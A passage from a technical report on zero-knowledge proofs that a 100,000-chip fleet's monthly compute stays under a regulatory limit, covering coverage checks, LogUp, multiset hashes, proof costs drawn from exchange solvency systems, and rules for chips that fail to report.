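Reordering the list doesn't change the polynomial, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. *Atlas* notes that a polynomial splits into factors like these in only one way, so two lists have equal polynomials exactly when they contain the same items, each the same number of times. Repeats matter because an identifier that appears twice contributes two factors.

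The regulator picks a random number r, called the challenge, and the proof compares the two products only at X = r, which avoids writing out a polynomial with 100,000 factors. With a field of size 97 and r = 20, the registry's factors are 17, 15, 12 and 8. The proof multiplies them one row at a time, keeping a running product. The table below shows the running products for the registry, an honest list of readings in a different order, and a dishonest list in which the operator has replaced chip 12 with a second copy of chip 8.

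| Row | Registry | Running product | Honest list | Running product | False list | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 61 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 53 | 12 | 80 | 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 | 36 | 5 | 36 | 5 | 54 |

The honest list ends at 36, like the registry. The false list ends at 54, so the regulator rejects it.

Exactly 3 of the 97 possible challenges would have let the false list pass, because subtracting its polynomial from the registry's leaves −4(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 8), which is zero only when X is 3, 5 or 8. The running product also checks the length of the list. If chip 12 were left out without a replacement, the false product would be 53, and the omission would go undetected only if the challenge were 3, 5, 8 or 13.

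The same reasoning gives a bound for any fleet. Two different lists of n identifiers give polynomials whose difference has degree at most n − 1, and a non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most n − 1 zeros. A random challenge from a field of size F therefore misses a fraud with probability at most (n − 1)/F. This is a simple case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which bounds how often a non-zero polynomial can be zero at a random point. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) applies the lemma the same way to a lookup check, with an error of at most the number of items divided by the field size.

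The bound is close to exact for the example fleet. Suppose the operator leaves out 3,859 busy chips and fills the gaps with copies of an idle one. The false list still contains 96,141 different registered chips, and a challenge equal to any of their identifiers makes both products zero, so they match. The check would therefore fail to detect the fraud for at least 96,141 challenges and at most 99,999.

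### How large the field must be

Many modern proof systems use fields of about 2^31 elements, because computers handle 31-bit numbers quickly. With 100,000 chips, the chance that a challenge from such a field misses a fraud is at most 99,999/2^31, or about 5 in 100,000.

That may be tolerable if the regulator picks the challenge itself and the operator has only one attempt, because the operator would then have a 99.995% chance of being caught. But most proofs avoid this exchange of messages by using the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the operator computes the challenge by hashing everything it has committed to so far. If it gets a challenge that would expose it, the operator can change one of the random numbers in its commitments and hash again to get a new one, without anybody seeing the failed attempts. On average it would need about 21,000 tries, which would take about six hours at one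 try per second.

With a field of 2^128 elements, the error falls to about 3 × 10^−34. An operator making a billion attempts per second for a century would have about a one in 10^15 chance of finding a challenge that hides the fraud.

A proof system can keep fast 31-bit arithmetic and still draw challenges from a much larger set. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the outputs of language models, does its arithmetic modulo a prime p of roughly two billion and draws challenges from an extension field of p^4 elements. For 100,000 chips, a field of 2^124 elements gives an error of about 1 in 2 × 10^32. Repeating the test with four separate 31-bit challenges uses the same amount of randomness but gives a larger error, about 1 in 2 × 10^17.

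### Fixing the lists before drawing the challenge

These bounds hold only if the operator settles on its list before it learns the challenge. Suppose the operator in the toy example knows that r will be 20 and wants to leave out chips 8 and 12. It needs two replacements whose factors multiply to the same value as (20 − 8) × (20 − 12), which is 96 in this field. It can choose any number for one, say 7, and solve for the other, which is 35. The list {3, 5, 7, 35} gives the same product as the real list, 36, and passes.

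Chips 7 and 35 do not exist, but the operator can generate keys for them and sign idle readings. In a field of size 97, the operator would only need to generate keys until one had the identifier 35. If the challenge had been 21, the result would have been 37 for the registry and 6 for the false list.

The order of steps therefore has to be as follows:

1. The registry's keeper publishes the root and the entry count.
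2. The operator commits to its full table, including every key and every reading.
3. The regulator sends a random challenge, or the operator derives one by hashing the commitments together with the root, the entry count, the period and the limit.
4. The operator proves that the two running products agree at that challenge.

If the program omitted the commitment to the readings from the hash in step 3, its proofs would still look normal. But the operator would know the challenge before choosing its readings and could repeat the attack above.

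### Keeping each reading with its chip

Comparing identifiers shows that every chip is on the list of readings, but it does not show that each chip is paired with its own usage. The ordered walk ensures this pairing because one row holds the entry, the key, the signatures and the readings. Larger proofs often check signatures in one table and add up usage in another, so they have to match whole rows between the tables.

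Suppose the signature table shows that chip 8 performed 6 units of work and chip 12 performed 1, but the operator enters 1 unit for both chips in the adding table. The identifiers still match, but the total is 5 units too low. When chip models carry different weights, swapping readings has the same effect as relabelling chips, because the operator can assign a busy chip's reading to an idle chip whose operations count for less.

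Ma and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which compresses each row into one number using a second random challenge, α. A row with identifier 8 and usage 6 becomes 8 + 6α, and the proof compares lists of these compressed numbers. With α = 10, the true rows become 68 and 22, and the operator's false rows become 18 and 22. At r = 20, the true rows give a product of 96 and the false rows give 93, and this mismatch exposes the fraud.

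The operator must not know α in advance either. If it knew that α would be 10, it could replace chip 8, which has usage 6, with an invented chip that has identifier 58 and usage 1, because both compress to 68. For rows with more than two fields, Ma and colleagues multiply each additional field by its own random number.

Compression also lets the proof use each chip's full identifier, a 256-bit public key that does not fit into a 31-bit number. If the operator kept only the first 31 bits of each key, a fleet of 100,000 chips would contain two or three pairs with the same shortened identifier, and the operator could substitute one chip in each pair for the other. Splitting each key into nine pieces and combining them with random multipliers makes the result depend on the whole key.

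### Adding reciprocals

Instead of comparing running products, a proof can compare the sums of the reciprocals 1/(r − identifier). Haböck (2023) developed this approach, now widely known as LogUp, in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*. He proves that two lists of equal length have the same product exactly when they have the same sum of reciprocals, provided the prime underlying the field is larger than the length of the lists.

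In a finite field, the reciprocal of a number is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by it. For the registry at r = 20, the reciprocals of the factors 17, 15, 12 and 8 are 40, 13, 89 and 85 in the field of size 97 (for example, 17 × 40 = 680, which leaves a remainder of 1). They add up to 227, or 33 after wrapping. The false list {3, 5, 8, 8} gives 40 + 13 + 89 + 89 = 231, or 37 after wrapping, so it fails. The operator supplies each reciprocal in an extra column, and the proof checks that it gives 1 when multiplied by the factor, so the proof does not have to divide.

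Haböck designed the method mainly for lookups, which show that every value in a list appears somewhere in a reference table. In a lookup, the operator supplies a multiplicity for each table entry, which is the number of times the list uses it, and the proof multiplies each reciprocal on the table side by its multiplicity. With the registry as the table and multiplicities 1, 1, 2 and 0, the table side becomes 40 + 13 + 178 + 0, which also wraps to 37. The false list passes because a lookup proves only that every counted chip is in the registry. A programmer who checked coverage with an ordinary lookup from a software library would accept false lists like this one. Fixing every multiplicity at 1 prevents this because, as Haböck notes, it turns the lookup into a test that the two lists match.

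He also mentions an intermediate version, in which the multiplicities may take any value except zero. It shows that the list uses every table entry at least once. He writes that he knows of no application for it, but proving a compute limit could be one. If each chip's usage stays with its identifier, counting a chip twice can only raise the total, so counting every chip at least once is enough for a safe upper bound. Requiring that each chip be counted exactly once is still better, since it needs no column of multiplicities and gives the true total.

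The reciprocal sum has about twice the error of the running product. Haböck's bound for one list checked against one table of the same length n is (2n − 1)/(F − n), plus small terms for the rest of the proof. For 100,000 chips this is about 9 in 100,000 in a 31-bit field and about 6 × 10^−34 in a 128-bit field. The challenge r should not equal a registered identifier, because r − identifier would then be zero and have no reciprocal. Haböck either has the verifier draw r from outside the table's values or accepts a tiny chance that an honest proof fails.

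His condition on the size of the prime matters for very large proofs. In a field that wraps at p, adding the same number p times gives zero, so p copies of a false value would cancel out undetected. *Sable*'s proof for a text of 16,384 tokens passing through Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, involves about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p, so it splits them into groups of at most 2^30. Eagen and Haböck (2024) describe a way to avoid the restriction. The problem does not arise for a fleet of 100,000 chips, because p is about 20,000 times larger than that.

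### Multiset hashes

Unlike the product and reciprocal methods, a multiset hash doesn't need a fresh random challenge for every proof. It turns a list into one short string that does not depend on the order of the items, so the operator can hash the registry's identifiers and the readings' identifiers separately and compare the results. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) introduced the idea. In that paper, a secure processor detects tampering by using one hash of everything written to outside memory and another of everything read back.

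Hashing each chip's identifier and combining the hashes with XOR does not prove that every chip was counted exactly once. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Any string XORed with itself gives zero, so a chip entered twice disappears from the result. Different chips can also cancel out. For example, the four-bit hashes 0011, 0101 and 0110 XOR to 0000, so leaving out all three chips doesn't change the result.

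Longer hashes do not help, because XOR is linear. Any 257 chips with 256-bit hashes include at least one group whose hashes XOR to zero, and an ordinary computer can find one in a fraction of a second. An operator who wants to hide 3,859 particular chips would XOR their hashes, then search about 300 other chips for a group with the same XOR, typically around 150 of them. It would leave out both groups and fill the empty rows with copies of one idle chip. If the number of copies is even, which the operator can arrange when it chooses the second group, the copies cancel too. The XOR then matches the registry's and the number of readings is 100,000, but the total is more than 10^25 operations too low.

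Clarke and colleagues describe four constructions that avoid this weakness:

- MSet-XOR-Hash keeps XOR but adds a secret key, a random number and a count of the items. It is secure only if one of the two lists has no repeats.
- MSet-Add-Hash uses ordinary addition modulo a large number, also with a secret key, and is secure even if both lists have repeats.
- MSet-Mu-Hash multiplies the hashes together in a large finite field and needs no key. Finding two lists with the same result would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, on which much public-key cryptography rests.
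- MSet-VAdd-Hash adds the hashes as vectors and also needs no key. It is faster than multiplication but produces much longer strings.

A sorted registry has no repeats, so the restriction on MSet-XOR-Hash would not matter for a fleet, but its secret key would be a problem. In the memory design, the trusted processor holds the key, and the attacker controls only what lies outside the processor. An operator that computes the hash inside its own proof must know the key, and could then find groups of chips whose hashes cancel out. That leaves the two versions without keys as candidates.

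MSet-Mu-Hash resembles the running product, except that it multiplies hashed identifiers instead of the differences r − identifier. It needs no challenge, but it requires a much larger field because discrete logarithms are hard only in fields of roughly 2,000 bits or more. The result is easy to maintain because when a chip joins the registry, the keeper only has to multiply the old value by the new chip's hash. Ten data centres can each hash their own chips, and the operator can multiply the ten results.

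### Which construction suits which fleet

| Construction | Order of readings | Needs its own challenge | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered walk | Registry order | No | A regulator or treaty partner that holds only the root |
| Increasing positions and count | Registry order | No | A system already built on membership proofs |
| Running product | Any | Yes | A regulator that holds the full list, with readings in a different order |
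| Reciprocal sum | Any | Yes | A proof that already uses reciprocal sums for its other checks |
| Multiset hash | Any | No | Registries that change often, or fleets spread over many sites |

The ordered walk suits the example fleet because the registry is already sorted, the operator can put its readings in the same order before starting the proof, and the method adds no challenges that could be implemented incorrectly.

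The running product, the reciprocal sum and the multiset hash each compare the readings with a list, but none of them ties that list to the registry root. If the proof does this by hashing all 100,000 entries, it repeats most of the computation in the ordered walk. A regulator that holds the full registry can remove this hashing from the proof by checking the root itself. It then computes the registry's product at the challenge with 100,000 multiplications and gives the result to the proof as a public input. The regulator learns nothing new from the product, because it is computed from a list the regulator already has.

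The reciprocal sum saves work mainly in proofs with many lookups. Haböck estimates that when 20 columns use the same table, his method takes less than a third as much work as Plookup, an older lookup method. Range checks on 100,000 usages produce many such columns, and a programmer who has already set up reciprocal sums for them can add the coverage check with little extra work, with its multiplicities fixed at 1.

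The AI-governance designs closest to this problem do not include the coverage step. In their conceptual overview, Petrie and colleagues say the hardware can combine many devices' records, but they include no step that compares the devices in the total with a list of those that should be there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name compute thresholds as the immediate use for their proofs of training. Before training starts, the developer would publish a hash covering the model's architecture, dataset and initial weights, but not the chips. The ordered walk would work on Petrie and colleagues' hardware with little change, since its processors already hold the private keys needed to sign claims. The walk would need a list of the matching public keys, fixed before the period begins.

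## What does such a proof cost for a fleet of 100,000 chips?

Checking the chips' signatures takes up nearly all the computing time of a coverage proof. The step that catches an omitted chip adds very little. For the example fleet, the ordered walk has to do this work inside the proof:

| Work | Per chip | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Check the signatures on the opening and closing readings | 2 signatures | 200,000 |
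| Hash the registry entry | 1 hash | 100,000 |
| Rebuild the tree above the entries | about 1 hash | 99,999 |
| Check that the usage is within range | 9 table lookups | 900,000 |
| Add the usage to the running total | 1 addition | 100,000 |

An operator that used a running product instead of the ordered walk would add a few multiplications per chip.

The range check takes nine lookups because a month's work at full speed is a 72-bit number, and each lookup covers 8 bits. The check takes little computation, but omitting one can invalidate the proof. Hacken's *Binance PoS tech assesment* (2023), a security audit of Binance's solvency proof, found that the program did not properly limit the value of a coin. An exchange could have added 864 invented customers with huge debts and made one overvalued coin appear to cover all those debts. Binance confirmed the flaw and adopted Hacken's fix. A fleet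 proof must also limit the weight for each chip type, because it multiplies usage by that weight.

The operator can halve the number of signature checks, because the closing reading for June is also the opening reading for July. If June's proof also gives the regulator a hash of all the closing readings, July's proof can start from that hash and check only the new signatures.

### Why signatures cost the most

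Checking one signature in ECDSA, a widely used scheme, takes thousands of multiplications of 256-bit numbers modulo the scheme's own prime. A proof system works modulo a different prime, often one of only 31 bits, so it must break each multiplication into many small steps. Deng and Clark cite an earlier system that needed about 500,000 equations for each key an exchange claimed to hold, and days of computing for 6,000 keys.

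Newer software is much faster. PSE, a research group that works on privacy for the Ethereum blockchain, reports 346 milliseconds to prove one ECDSA signature with Miden, a program with built-in support for ECDSA's arithmetic. Another program, Binius, proved the SHA-256 hash of a 2,048-byte input in 103 milliseconds. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, so this is about 3 milliseconds per block. Each chip requires three blocks, one for its entry and two for its share of the tree, which take about 9 milliseconds, and two signatures, which take 692 milliseconds.

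On these figures, signatures make up almost 99% of the work. The comparison is rough because the two timings come from different programs and both include fixed start-up time, but only a very large error would change the ranking.

### Carrying sums up a tree

The closest deployed systems are the proofs that cryptocurrency exchanges use to total their customers' balances. In Maxwell and Todd's summation tree, each leaf holds one customer's balance and a hash of the customer's details. Each node above holds a hash of the two nodes below it and the sum of their balances, so the root holds the total the exchange owes its customers. A customer who receives the hashes and sums of the neighbouring nodes along the path to the root can check that the total includes their balance.

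The original version had a flaw, because each hash covered only the sum of the two balances below. Suppose an exchange owes Alice 5 coins and Bob 8, but writes 8 instead of 13 in the node above them. It tells Alice that her neighbour has 3 coins and tells Bob that his neighbour has none. Both get a total of 8 and compute the same hash, so both accept. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) adopts a fix that hashes the two balances separately. Alice's figures (5 and 3) and Bob's (0 and 8) then give different hashes, and at most one can match the tree. A fleet proof has to avoid the same mistake by taking each partial sum from the proof that computed it, never from the operator.

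The tree also discloses too much. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, by Chu, La Duca and Gomes, shows that a customer's path reveals a neighbour's balance and the total balances of larger and larger groups of customers. A regulator who received such a path for a chip would learn how busy neighbouring chips in the tree had been, so the sums have to stay inside the zero-knowledge proof.

### Splitting the fleet and combining the proofs

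An operator can split the fleet into batches, prove them on separate machines, and then combine the results. A proof that checks other proofs is a recursive proof. OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a help page from another large exchange, describes this two-stage method. Obici, in *PoRv2*, presents an open-source version that uses batches of 512 customers and combines eight proofs at a time. With the same settings, the example fleet would need four steps:

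1. The operator cuts the sorted registry into 195 runs of 512 consecutive entries and a last run of 160.
2. For each run, a batch proof does the ordered walk and produces three values: the hash of its part of the tree, the sum of its chips' usage, and the number of chips it added up.
3. A combining proof checks up to eight of these proofs, hashes their hashes together, and adds up their sums and their counts. Three rounds reduce 196 proofs to 25, then 4, then 1.
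4. The final proof compares the hash with the registry root, the count with the published number of entries, and the sum with the limit.

That makes 226 proofs in all, and the regulator sees only the last.

The hash alone may not reveal a missing branch, because anyone can compute a Merkle root from a branch's hash without opening the branch. The four-chip registry has leaf hashes 6, 17, 51 and 69 and root 83. If its chips used 4, 6, 1 and 3 units, the left half produces hash 63, sum 10 and count 2, and the right half produces hash 18, sum 4 and count 2. Combining them gives hash 83, sum 14 and count 4.

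Suppose the combining program allows empty branches, as Obici's does to fill incomplete groups. The operator submits the right half as an empty branch with hash 18, sum 0 and count 0. The root is still 83, but the total falls to 10 and the count to 2. The regulator knows that the registry has four entries, so it rejects the proof. This check works only if each batch proof adds one to the count for every reading it has checked, because an operator who could enter the count directly would enter 4.

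Proving each rack or hall separately is awkward because the registry is sorted by public key, so the chips of one hall are scattered throughout it. The simplest solution is to gather the readings in one place, since 200,000 signed readings take up only about 20 megabytes. If a site has to prove its own chips, the registry's keeper can give each site its own branch of the tree. Alternatively, each hall can compute its own running product and the operator can combine them, but then every hall must commit to its readings before anyone draws the challenge.

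### What exchange proofs cost

Binance divides its customers into batches of 864. For customers who may hold 350 different assets, one batch takes about 110 seconds on a server with 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. Binance planned to run 1,000 such servers for two hours, at a cost of about $1,000. A list of 100,000 customers would make 116 batches, which would take one server about three and a half hours. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* reports a faster rate of about one minute for 700 users on 32 cores, or 143 minutes for 100,000.

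Much of that time is spent on work that a chip fleet does not need. In *Notus*, Xin, Haghighi and colleagues (2024) adjusted Binance's own benchmark to 1,024 customers and got 124.4 seconds. Their simplified version, which only inserted 1,024 entries into a tree of the same depth, took 15 seconds. At that rate, 100,000 entries would take 24 minutes. Even the simplified version recomputes a path of 28 hashes for each new entry, while the ordered walk needs about two hashes per chip.

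OKX chose a proof system that generates proofs faster but makes them larger. Xin and colleagues report that its proof for about 25 million customers, in roughly 2,000 groups, took up 1.2 gigabytes, or about 600 kilobytes per group. Recursion makes the final proof much smaller. Obici's system, which builds on OKX's, covered 750,000 customers in 8 minutes on an Apple laptop and produced a final proof of less than 500 kilobytes. At the same rate, 100,000 entries would take about a minute.

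Notus, the design by Xin and colleagues, replaces the Merkle tree with an RSA accumulator, a single large number that stands for the whole set of customers. Each entry includes a chain of hashes of the customer's past transactions, and in every period the exchange proves that it has only added to these chains. A customer who checks once a year can therefore detect tampering from months earlier. Proving 1,024 changes took 3.7 seconds and produced a 256-byte proof.

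*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* compares four designs on the same machine, each with 65,536 customers. They include DAPOL+, a summation tree with hidden balances, and the paper's own permissioned design, in which customers sign every change to their balance. The last column of the table extrapolates each rate to 100,000 entries.

| Design | Balance updates per second | Time for 100,000 updates |
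|---|---|---|
| DAPOL+ | 0.267 | 4.3 days |
| Notus | 3.69 | 7.5 hours |
| Xiezhi (Deng and Clark) | 145 | 11.5 minutes |
| Permissioned design | 369 | 4.5 minutes |

Notus looks far slower here than in its designers' own test because these rates include the time to prepare a separate proof for each customer. Xin and colleagues found that this preparation took at least 95% of Notus's running time. Xiezhi's rate is too favourable because its code doesn't produce individual proofs. A chip fleet doesn't need these proofs, since chips, unlike customers, don't check whether the total includes them.

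The main difference from the chip case is that most of these systems check no signature for each entry, because the exchange records the balances itself. Deng and Clark do check keys on the asset side, but an exchange can reuse that step until its keys change, whereas chips sign new readings every month. The exchange figures show that hashing, range checks and addition for 100,000 chips take between a minute and a few hours on one machine, but they are little help in estimating how long the signature checks would take.

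### What the signatures add

The time needed to check signatures depends on how the chips sign. The table gives the time one machine would take to do the fleet's 200,000 checks, based on three published speeds.

| Signature and proof software | Published speed | Time for 200,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256 curve), Noir in a web browser | 2.06 seconds each | 4.8 days |
| ECDSA, Miden | 0.346 seconds each | 19 hours |
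| XMSS, leanVM | about 500 per second | 7 minutes |

The browser figure comes from *p256-proving-benchmark*, which used an Apple M1 laptop. XMSS is a signature scheme built only from hashes, so a proof can check it without ECDSA's awkward arithmetic. LeanVM is a small program Ethereum developers designed to combine such signatures. Its speed comes second-hand from a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), who adds that LeanVM handled about 1,000 signatures per second before the developers simplified it to support recursion.

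A signer must never use the same part of an XMSS key twice, so it has to record which parts it has used. *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* explains that this suits Ethereum, whose validators sign exactly once per period. It would suit a chip that signs one reading a month equally well. SPHINCS+, another hash-based scheme, needs no such record but takes about ten times as many hashes to check as XMSS.

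These estimates could be too high or too low. Proving signatures in large batches should be faster than proving them singly, because the fixed work is shared among more signatures. But the table leaves out the work of combining proofs, which can be considerable. LambdaClass' *ethlambda* describes a test network where recursive combination overloaded the computers doing it until engineers cut the time to about a third. Counting a program's steps also doesn't reliably predict proving time, since *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* found that the relationship varies widely between operations. The speed of leanVM, which is part of leanEthereum's *leanMultisig* project, depends on a security assumption too. According to the project's notes, the target of about 128 bits of security rests on an unproven conjecture.

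The proof for the example fleet should therefore take between about ten minutes and five days on one machine, and around a day with ordinary ECDSA signatures and good software. The work splits easily, so 100 machines could finish even the five-day version in a little over an hour, plus the time to combine the proofs. At the $0.56 an hour that Binance paid per server, five days on one machine costs about $67. The fleet itself would cost around $3 billion at the 2025 price of H100s, so the price of the proof should not deter any operator.

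### Taking the signatures out of the proof

The permissioned design avoids proving signatures one by one. Its customers use a variant of BLS signatures, which anyone can add together into a single signature that the auditors check once against the sum of the signers' public keys. A chip fleet could go further by requiring every registered chip to sign once per period. The regulator would add up all the keys in the registry in advance, and the check against that sum would fail if any chip's signature were missing. The registry's keeper would have to make each chip prove, on joining, that it holds its own private key. Otherwise, an operator could invent keys that cancel out others in the sum.

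This saving makes registration slower. With 65,536 customers, creating a key for each new one takes 28 seconds of computing, and would probably take much longer on a chip's small security processor. Quantum computers could also break BLS signatures, and *SNARK-Based Aggregation* notes that no known quantum-resistant scheme lets signatures be added together in this way.

If the regulator holds the full registry, a simpler option is for each chip to sign a commitment to its reading instead of the reading itself. The operator would hand over 100,000 commitments and signatures, about 10 megabytes, and the regulator would check the signatures with ordinary software, which handles thousands per second. The proof would only have to show that the hidden readings match the commitments, which takes another hash or two per chip. The chip would have to create the commitment itself and give the operator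 the random number used in it, so its designers would need to plan for this before production.

### What the proof reveals

The public inputs are the registry root, the number of entries, the period and the limit. A regulator that holds the registry already knows the number of entries, but a treaty partner or a competitor may learn a good deal from it. Anyone who knows that number and the chips' speed can calculate the fleet's capacity for the month. In the example, a valid proof that the total was at most 10^26 shows that the fleet ran at no more than 39% of capacity. A series of monthly proofs would also show how fast the fleet was growing.

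A proof can reveal the count even when the published inputs omit it. A commenter on Chu and colleagues' design pointed out that the number of levels in a summation tree gives away the approximate number of customers. A tree with 17 levels, for example, has between 65,537 and 131,072 entries. Separate proofs for each hall would reveal the number of halls. Groth16, the proof system that Binance and Notus use, produces proofs of the same size however many entries they cover. But it needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs, so a regulator should not let the operator run the setup alone.

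Chalkias and colleagues suggest hiding the number of customers by adding fake accounts with zero balances. The keeper of a chip registry could pad the example list to 131,072 entries and publish that number. The 31,072 dummy entries would need their own status, so that the proof would accept them without a signature and count their usage as zero. Only the keeper should be allowed to assign that status, because an operator that could mark a working chip as a dummy could leave that chip out of the sum.

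## What happens to chips that do not report, break down or change hands?

A coverage proof for the example fleet needs a valid closing reading from all 100,000 chips. If one chip has failed by the last day of the month, the operator cannot produce the proof, however little the fleet has computed. The regulator needs a rule for chips that do not report. It cannot just excuse them, because an operator could then disconnect its 3,859 busiest chips, report them as broken and pass the check.

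### Opening and closing readings

A chip's counter works like a car's odometer, so its usage for a month is the closing reading minus the opening reading. July's opening reading must equal June's closing reading. If the operator could instead use a reading from three days into July, those three days would never appear in any proof, and the example fleet could pass every month this way. With linked readings, three days left out at the end of June count towards July, so the operator gains only once, in the first month. The regulator can remove that gain too by publishing a random number when the period ends and requiring each chip to include it in its signed closing reading, so that the reading can't be signed early.

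The counter must never return to zero. A 64-bit counter that counted single operations would run out after about five hours at 10^15 operations per second. It would restart 140 times in a month, so the difference between two readings a month apart would be less than 1% of the true usage. A counter that advanced once per billion operations would last more than 500,000 years.

The counter only rises, so if a chip misses a month's reading, its next reading still includes that month's usage. Suppose a chip runs at full capacity through June and July but gives no reading for June. Its reading at the end of July is 5.184 × 10^21 higher than at the end of May, which is twice the most a chip can do in a month. At most half of that increase can come from July, so the chip must have run at full capacity in June as well.

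A delay in reporting can still help an operator whose computing varies from month to month. Suppose the fleet performs 1.1 × 10^26 operations in June and 8 × 10^25 in July. If 3,859 chips running at full speed don't report in June and the regulator counts their work as zero, the June total falls just below the limit. Adding the missing work to July raises that month's total to only 9 × 10^25, so the two-month total is correct but neither month shows a violation.

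If a chip never reports again, its unreported usage is lost. Scrapping 3,859 chips would cost an operator about $120 million at the 2025 price of H100s. An operator that falsely claimed to have scrapped them and ran them elsewhere would avoid that cost.

### How many chips fall silent in an honest fleet?

Most published failure figures count interruptions to training jobs, and many of those interruptions leave the chip able to report. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 100,000-GPU training job on Meta's hardware has a failure every 18 minutes, or 2,400 in 30 days. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, they found that GPU memory faults caused the most interruptions, at 23%, but software bugs, reboots and maintenance of the host computer also caused some. At ByteDance, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Noisy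 Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* that 41% of the maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs concerned hardware, 13% the building or its environment, and 46% software.

Even a chip that disappears from its host often comes back. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures among 504 GPUs in 55 days. In two of them, a GPU lost its connection to the host, a fault normally treated with a reboot. In two others, a whole machine became unreachable. Each machine in that cluster holds eight GPUs, so one network fault can stop eight chips from reporting.

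Data on lasting failures are scarcer. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from the Titan supercomputer over nearly seven years. The first failure was a lost connection for 1,127 of them and a memory error for 3,093, a combined rate of roughly 3% a year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates an annual failure rate of about 9% from Meta's training of Llama 3, but that figure counts every interruption caused by a GPU or its memory as a failed chip. The highest rate is IBM's, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), of 2–5% hardware failures a month, many of which needed vendor repair.

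A monthly proof must account for the chips that cannot report when the month closes, and their number depends heavily on repair times. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of Nvidia's A100 and H100, puts the availability of GPU servers at 99.5%, which would mean 500 of 100,000 chips out of service at any moment. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) reports cutting the time to return a faulty server to service from 116 hours to 12 on a cluster of 2,144 accelerators. If each of the 80 daily failures in Salpekar and colleagues' estimate took out a server with eight chips, a 12-hour repair would leave about 320 chips unable to report at any time, and a 116-hour repair about 3,100.

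A grace period of a few days would reduce these numbers. A closing reading taken on 3 July is safe to use for June because it can only overstate June's usage, and July's usage is then counted from the same reading.

### Rejecting, charging or excusing a silent chip

The strictest rule is to reject a claim if any chip it covers does not report. As precedent, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that states can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a chip failure, unlike a refusal, is not the operator's choice, and with hundreds of chips out of service at any moment, an honest fleet of this size would almost never pass.

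A regulator could instead tolerate a fixed share of silent chips, but the 3,859 chips the example operator has to hide fall within the monthly failure range that IBM reported. A 4% tolerance would let the fraud through, while a 1% tolerance would fail honest operators with slow repairs and still let others hide 2.592 × 10^24 operations.

Assuming that each chip that does not report ran at its physical maximum avoids this problem. Each row of the proof's table has a flag. If the flag is off, the row needs a signed closing reading, as before. If it is on, the proof skips the signature and enters the chip's rated speed multiplied by the length of the period, which is 2.592 × 10^21 operations. The rated speed comes from the chip type in the registry entry, which the operator cannot change. Every entry still contributes exactly once, so the proof covers the whole registry.

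The operator may set the flag on any chip without evidence of a fault, because the compute counted for a flagged chip is never less than what the chip did. The regulator does not need to know which chips were silent or why. However, the rated speed must be a true maximum, or the operator could hide compute by silencing a chip that can exceed it. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest that, in location checks, if a chip's replies are too slow to rule out a restricted location, the regulator can assume that the chip is there.

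With 500 silent chips, the charge is 500 × 2.592 × 10^21 = 1.296 × 10^24 operations, or 1.3% of the limit. The table shows the charge at other failure rates, pessimistically assuming that every chip that fails during the month is still silent at the end.

| Basis for the estimate | Silent chips | Charge (operations) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, about 3% a year | 260 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 0.7% |
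| Servers unavailable 0.5% of the time | 500 | 1.296 × 10^24 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 training, 9% a year | 740 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.9% |
| One failure every 18 minutes | 2,400 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 6.2% |
| IBM, 2–5% a month | 2,000–5,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.2–13% |

The rule has little effect on an honest operator unless its fleet's total is close to the limit. Suppose the true total is 9.9 × 10^25 and the silent chips did an average amount of work before they failed. With 500 silent chips, the proof gives 9.98 × 10^25 and the claim passes. With 2,400, it gives 1.03 × 10^26 and the claim fails, even though the operator complied. The operator would have to leave more room below the limit, repair its chips faster or read them more often. If every chip signs a reading each day, the proof can use the last one and assume maximum use only for the days since. This would roughly halve the compute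 assumed at the maximum rate if failures were spread evenly over the month.

A fleet of up to 38,580 such chips could pass without any readings, because it could not exceed 10^26 operations in 30 days even at full speed.

Suppose a chip misses its June report and reports again at the end of July. The difference between its July and May readings covers both months, and the regulator has already charged June at the maximum. The safe charge for July is the smaller of that difference and the monthly maximum, because the chip's July usage cannot exceed either. The operator can correct June's charge downwards in the same way. Subtracting June's charge from the difference would instead let the operator save up unused allowance. A chip that was idle and silent in June and ran at full capacity in July would show a difference of 2.592 × 10^21, the same as June's charge, so its July charge would be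 zero.

### Carrying an old figure forward

Some rules fill a gap in reporting with an earlier value. CustomsMobile's copy of 40 CFR 98.475, part of the US greenhouse-gas reporting rules, has companies estimate a missing quarterly mass or volume from the nearest previous period if no other permitted method works. This is reasonable when a company has little to gain from missing data. If a compute limit used the same rule, an operator could leave 3,859 chips idle in May, run them at full capacity in June without reporting, and have their June usage counted as zero in the proof.

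If a chip does not report, carrying forward its last counter reading is worse than carrying forward its last reported monthly usage. The closing reading then equals the opening reading, so the chip's usage counts as zero, however much it was used the month before.

### Retirement and destruction

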